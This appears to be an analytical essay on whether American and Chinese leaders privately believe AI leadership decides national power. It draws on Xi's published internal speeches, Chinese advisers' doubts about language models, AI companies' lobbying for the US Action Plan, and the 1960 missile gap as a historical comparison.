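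Trump has kept to his usual line elsewhere. In September he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins", and he has called losing the race "not acceptable", the Los Angeles Times reports. In November he told the leaders of India, Japan and Australia that AI was the greatest opportunity for economic growth since the industrial revolution. He has used the slogan with voters, legislators and foreign governments, but all of these audiences were public. In the dispute where he had to weigh chips against his friendship with Xi, he said he understood both sides.

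The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that officials in Beijing think divisions within the Trump administration are driving the latest restrictions, which gives them a reason to stay close to Trump. If Xi's advisers share this view, they do not see the US government as united behind a plan for permanent dominance. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University was less hopeful, saying no summit would change America's basic choice to compete.

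### Whom the Politburo hears

Two scientists have lectured the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025. Party officials choose each lecturer and rehearse the talk with him, so his views show what Xi's staff wanted the leadership to hear, and perhaps what Xi already thought.

Zheng, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, was lead author of a 2017 paper on hybrid-augmented intelligence, which pairs people with machines. The State Council included the idea in its AI plan that year. Zheng is one of the Chinese scientists who expect AGI to come from machines that act in the physical world. According to Qian, Zheng told the Shanghai AI conference three months after the lecture that a system given a broad goal should break it into tasks, act, and learn from the results.

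Gao's language is closer to the American kind. In February 2025 he wrote in the party newspaper, *People's Daily*, that AI was moving from "weak", meaning systems built for one task, to "strong", and called it a strategic commanding height in the competition between great powers. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* quotes him as the best recent evidence that Beijing is racing. Yin Hejun, the science minister, had already called AI the largest variable reshaping national competitiveness. Both men think AI matters a great deal to China's place in the world, but neither phrase shows whether they think a country that falls behind could recover.

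Most of the other advisers doubt that language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will lead to AGI. In May 2025 The Economist counted at least a dozen prominent researchers and officials who had questioned whether such models can reason, including Wu Zhaohui, a former senior official at the science ministry, who wanted China to explore different routes to AGI. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said Chinese experts generally expect AGI later than Americans do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China, likewise found that most influential advisers think language models are a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Some disagree, including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, who thinks large models will remain the foundation for everything that follows.

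Chinese sceptics of language models have interests too, since a scientist who persuades officials that these models are a dead end improves his own chances of funding. Zhu Songchun, who warned that China would "always remain followers" if it copied the American path, runs a state laboratory that pursues a different one. When he gave that warning, the Shanghai government was offering money for new kinds of AI architecture.

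The same adviser can also say different things to different audiences. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and a founder of the AI company Zhipu, has said that Zhipu does research related to superintelligence and aims to lead the world. In May 2025 he wrote in the party journal *Qiushi* that China should be a fast follower of American innovation and make applications more cheaply and quickly. A company might reasonably follow first and try to lead later, but Xi's officials were more likely to read the modest version in *Qiushi*.

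The advisers' doubts are about how soon and by what route AGI will come. A Chinese leader who shared them could still think AGI would be decisive if it arrived in 2045. This is the form of the strong belief that Beijing's refusal of the H200s did not rule out.

### What Xi says behind closed doors

The party sometimes publishes Xi's speeches to Chinese officials long after he gives them. These are the closest outsiders get to his private remarks, though editors may have trimmed the text before publication.

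In January 2013, two months after taking power, Xi told senior party members that capitalism would eventually die out and socialism would win. He said that China had to prepare to win the initiative, win the advantage and win the future (赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来). *Qiushi* printed the passage in 2019. It already contains half of his 2025 phrase on AI. A widely read English translation of the speech rendered 赢得优势 ("win the advantage") as having "the dominant position". Xi therefore believed in a long contest with the United States, and expected China to come out ahead, well before he said much about AI. His ambition is greater than his remarks on AI alone suggest, but it did not come from AI.

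Another speech, which Xi gave to the party's top economic commission in April 2020, is more useful because it shows how he talks about technological power when he doesn't expect foreigners to be listening. He said China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it, so that it could deter other countries from cutting off its supplies. *Qiushi* published the speech about six months later. He also wanted China to develop "assassin's mace" (杀手锏) technologies, a term for trump cards, and to strengthen its lead in high-speed rail, electrical equipment, new energy and communications equipment. He did not list AI, but China did not lead in AI in 2020, so the omission proves little. His concern with dependence, and with who can cut off whom, is also the best explanation of why his government turned away chips that Washington was willing to sell.

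### Believers and sceptics on Beijing

The ChinaTalk article that quotes Gao is written as a debate between a "Believer", who thinks Beijing is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic". It dates from early 2025 and some of it is out of date, but it is useful because each side responds to the other's arguments.

The Believer starts with the Politburo's 2023 reference to 通用人工智能, a term often translated as AGI. The Skeptic replies that Chinese official media usually explain a big announcement afterwards, and that a *People's Daily* article two months later described the term as AI that can do several kinds of task and is still at an early stage. The industry ministry then invited bids for "AGI" projects, in a list that also included the metaverse and brain-computer interfaces. The AGI projects were to build data centres with 1,024 chips, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The ministry's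 list is the strongest evidence on the sceptical side, because officials who believed AGI was a decisive technology would not have grouped it with the metaverse.

The Believer's better evidence is that in January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the AI industry. Its chairman said large models were reshaping the global political and economic order. The pledge comes to about $28 billion a year, roughly a third of what an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost China. But much of it was to be loans, bonds and insurance. The Skeptic notes that it also covered robots, drones and new materials, and that state banks are not known for funding ambitious, risky projects.

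The Believer also argues that people would worry about AI wiping out humanity only if they thought it could become enormously powerful. *Qiushi*'s warning of an "intelligence explosion" in November 2026 has since strengthened this argument, but the warning is evidence of a belief that AI could become very powerful, not that one country will win the AI race.

ChinaTalk sides with the Skeptic in the debate, finding no clear evidence that senior policymakers expect AGI soon. It said its verdict would change if Beijing began radically centralising resources and also changed its tone. The tone has since changed, as the Five-Year Plan calls for exploring AGI and Xi has talked about losing control. But Beijing has not radically centralised resources. H200 chips, for example, were rationed among several companies.

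Chinese laboratories have grown more ambitious, but their idea of AGI tends to be practical. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, they define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, so its views may reach officials more easily.

### What the companies asked for

In its early 2025 proposal for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". It said the race was effectively over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not, and that "America loses, as does the success of democratic AI." Newspapers and authors were then suing OpenAI, alleging that it had trained its models on their work without permission. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke write that American laboratories use such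 arguments to ask for energy for data centres, an end to state regulation, and the right to use copyrighted material.

Other companies cited the same threat but asked for different policies. Anthropic wanted government testing of powerful models and tighter controls on chip exports. Its head, Dario Amodei, argues that selling American chips to China helps Chinese models win the customers that Washington wants. Jensen Huang of Nvidia warned in May 2025 that if American firms did not compete in China, Chinese technology would "diffuse all around the world", and argued that Washington should therefore let Nvidia sell there. That month the heads of OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave lobbied for lighter regulation and presented AI as central to America's position in the world.

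Each company's request suited its business, except perhaps Anthropic's call for testing, which would have burdened Anthropic as well. The race with China can evidently justify either selling chips or banning their sale, so the requests that officials adopted are informative about their beliefs. At the launch of the Action Plan, Trump said AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from, since China did not. He later moved against state AI laws and let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. He adopted the requests that removed restrictions more readily than Anthropic's, which should have seemed the most urgent to someone who strongly believed that AI leadership decides national power. He did keep the newest chips out of China, but OpenAI and Nvidia got much more of what they wanted than Anthropic did.

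Buchanan argued on ChinaTalk that technical understanding moves policy on chips and AI more than passion or lobbying does. That may be true of the Biden White House, which kept its chip controls against Nvidia's wishes, but it is harder to apply to an administration in which the head of Nvidia could telephone the president.

### Why a motive to exaggerate settles little

Profiting from talk of an AI race doesn't show that the speaker disbelieves it, even when the speaker is an AI company, though critics sometimes infer this. Suppose there was a 90% chance that OpenAI would tell the White House that China is close behind, whether or not it believed this. Its letter saying so would then be no evidence either way, so an observer who thought there was a 40% chance that the company was sincere should still think so after reading it.

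In a 2025 speech, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, announced that the company was pursuing AGI. The writer Afra argued in a guest column for ChinaTalk that Wu was sincere. The editor who introduced the column agreed, but thought the jump in Alibaba's share price better explained Wu's announcement.

Officials' beliefs are harder to infer than companies', because officials may sincerely believe a company that is exaggerating. Lobbying is evidence of what they have heard, but learning what they think requires evidence that they knew something different from what they said in public. Historians have such evidence in one famous case.

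### Kennedy's missile gap

In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy told the Senate that the United States was about to fall dangerously behind the Soviet Union in long-range missiles, and he repeated the charge in his 1960 presidential campaign. He had grounds for it. The Soviets had launched the first satellite in 1957, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bragged that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and official American estimates had forecast hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years.

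President Eisenhower had better information from U-2 spy planes, which had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1956 and had not found the missiles, but he would not reveal the flights to rebut the claim. By his own account, CIA director Allen Dulles referred Kennedy to the Defense Department when Kennedy, by then the Democratic nominee, asked him how the missile race stood. So Kennedy may well have believed the claim in 1960, or at least had no clear reason to stop believing it. In his last message to Congress, in January 1961, Eisenhower said the missile gap showed "every sign" of being a fiction.

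Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, reviewed the evidence in his first weeks and told reporters on 6 February 1961, in what he thought was a private briefing, that there was no missile gap. The newspapers printed it, and he later recalled offering to resign. On 8 February Kennedy told a press conference that it was too early to judge. In September the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, finally said in a public speech that the United States was well ahead.

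For several months, the administration knew or strongly suspected that there was no missile gap but would not say so. Yet in March 1961 Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to make Minuteman missiles twice as fast, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Alarm about the gap had helped to create the programme, which no longer depended on it. Anyone who inferred Kennedy's private belief from his 1961 budget would have been wrong, which is a reason for caution about inferring American and Chinese leaders' beliefs from their AI budgets.

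With AI, leaders' private views are less likely to differ from their public ones than with the missile gap, and any difference would be harder to prove. The missile gap concerned how many missiles a particular country had, which photographs could show. The gap between American and Chinese models is mostly public, because companies release models and outsiders test them. People dispute what a lead will be worth in ten years, and no classified photograph can show that. A president might have secret intelligence about Beijing's plans, but not about whether superintelligence can overcome nuclear deterrence.

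In 1960 the government held the best evidence on the missile gap, and candidates guessed. In 2026 the AI laboratories know their own systems better than the government does, so a president who wanted to check whether the alarm was justified would have to ask some of the people who raised it. Kennedy also made his claim from opposition, whereas Trump has made his in office, with the intelligence agencies reporting to him. If Trump privately knew that the race mattered less than he says, someone close to him would probably know why by now. The leaks from his quarrelling cabinet contain no sign of this, which is modest evidence that he isn't hiding a contrary view, though he may not have thought much about it.

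### Asking officials directly

A survey that asked the right question would be a simpler way to find out what officials think than leaks or old speeches. A ChinaTalk reader who takes part in Track II dialogues, unofficial meetings between experts from rival countries, said that in his experience sceptics about AGI outnumbered believers. He called this "hardly dispositive", and it covers only people whose governments allow them to attend.

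The wording of a survey would matter, because almost any official in Washington or Beijing would agree that AI is vital to national power, however strongly they believe that AI leadership decides it. A useful survey would ask whether a country that fell two years behind in AI could later catch up, and whether the respondent would sell the rival advanced chips in return for a good trade deal. The answers would also need to be anonymous, which is difficult to promise a Chinese official. Even a perfect survey would reach the people who write the briefings but not the Politburo's roughly two dozen members, who don't fill in questionnaires.
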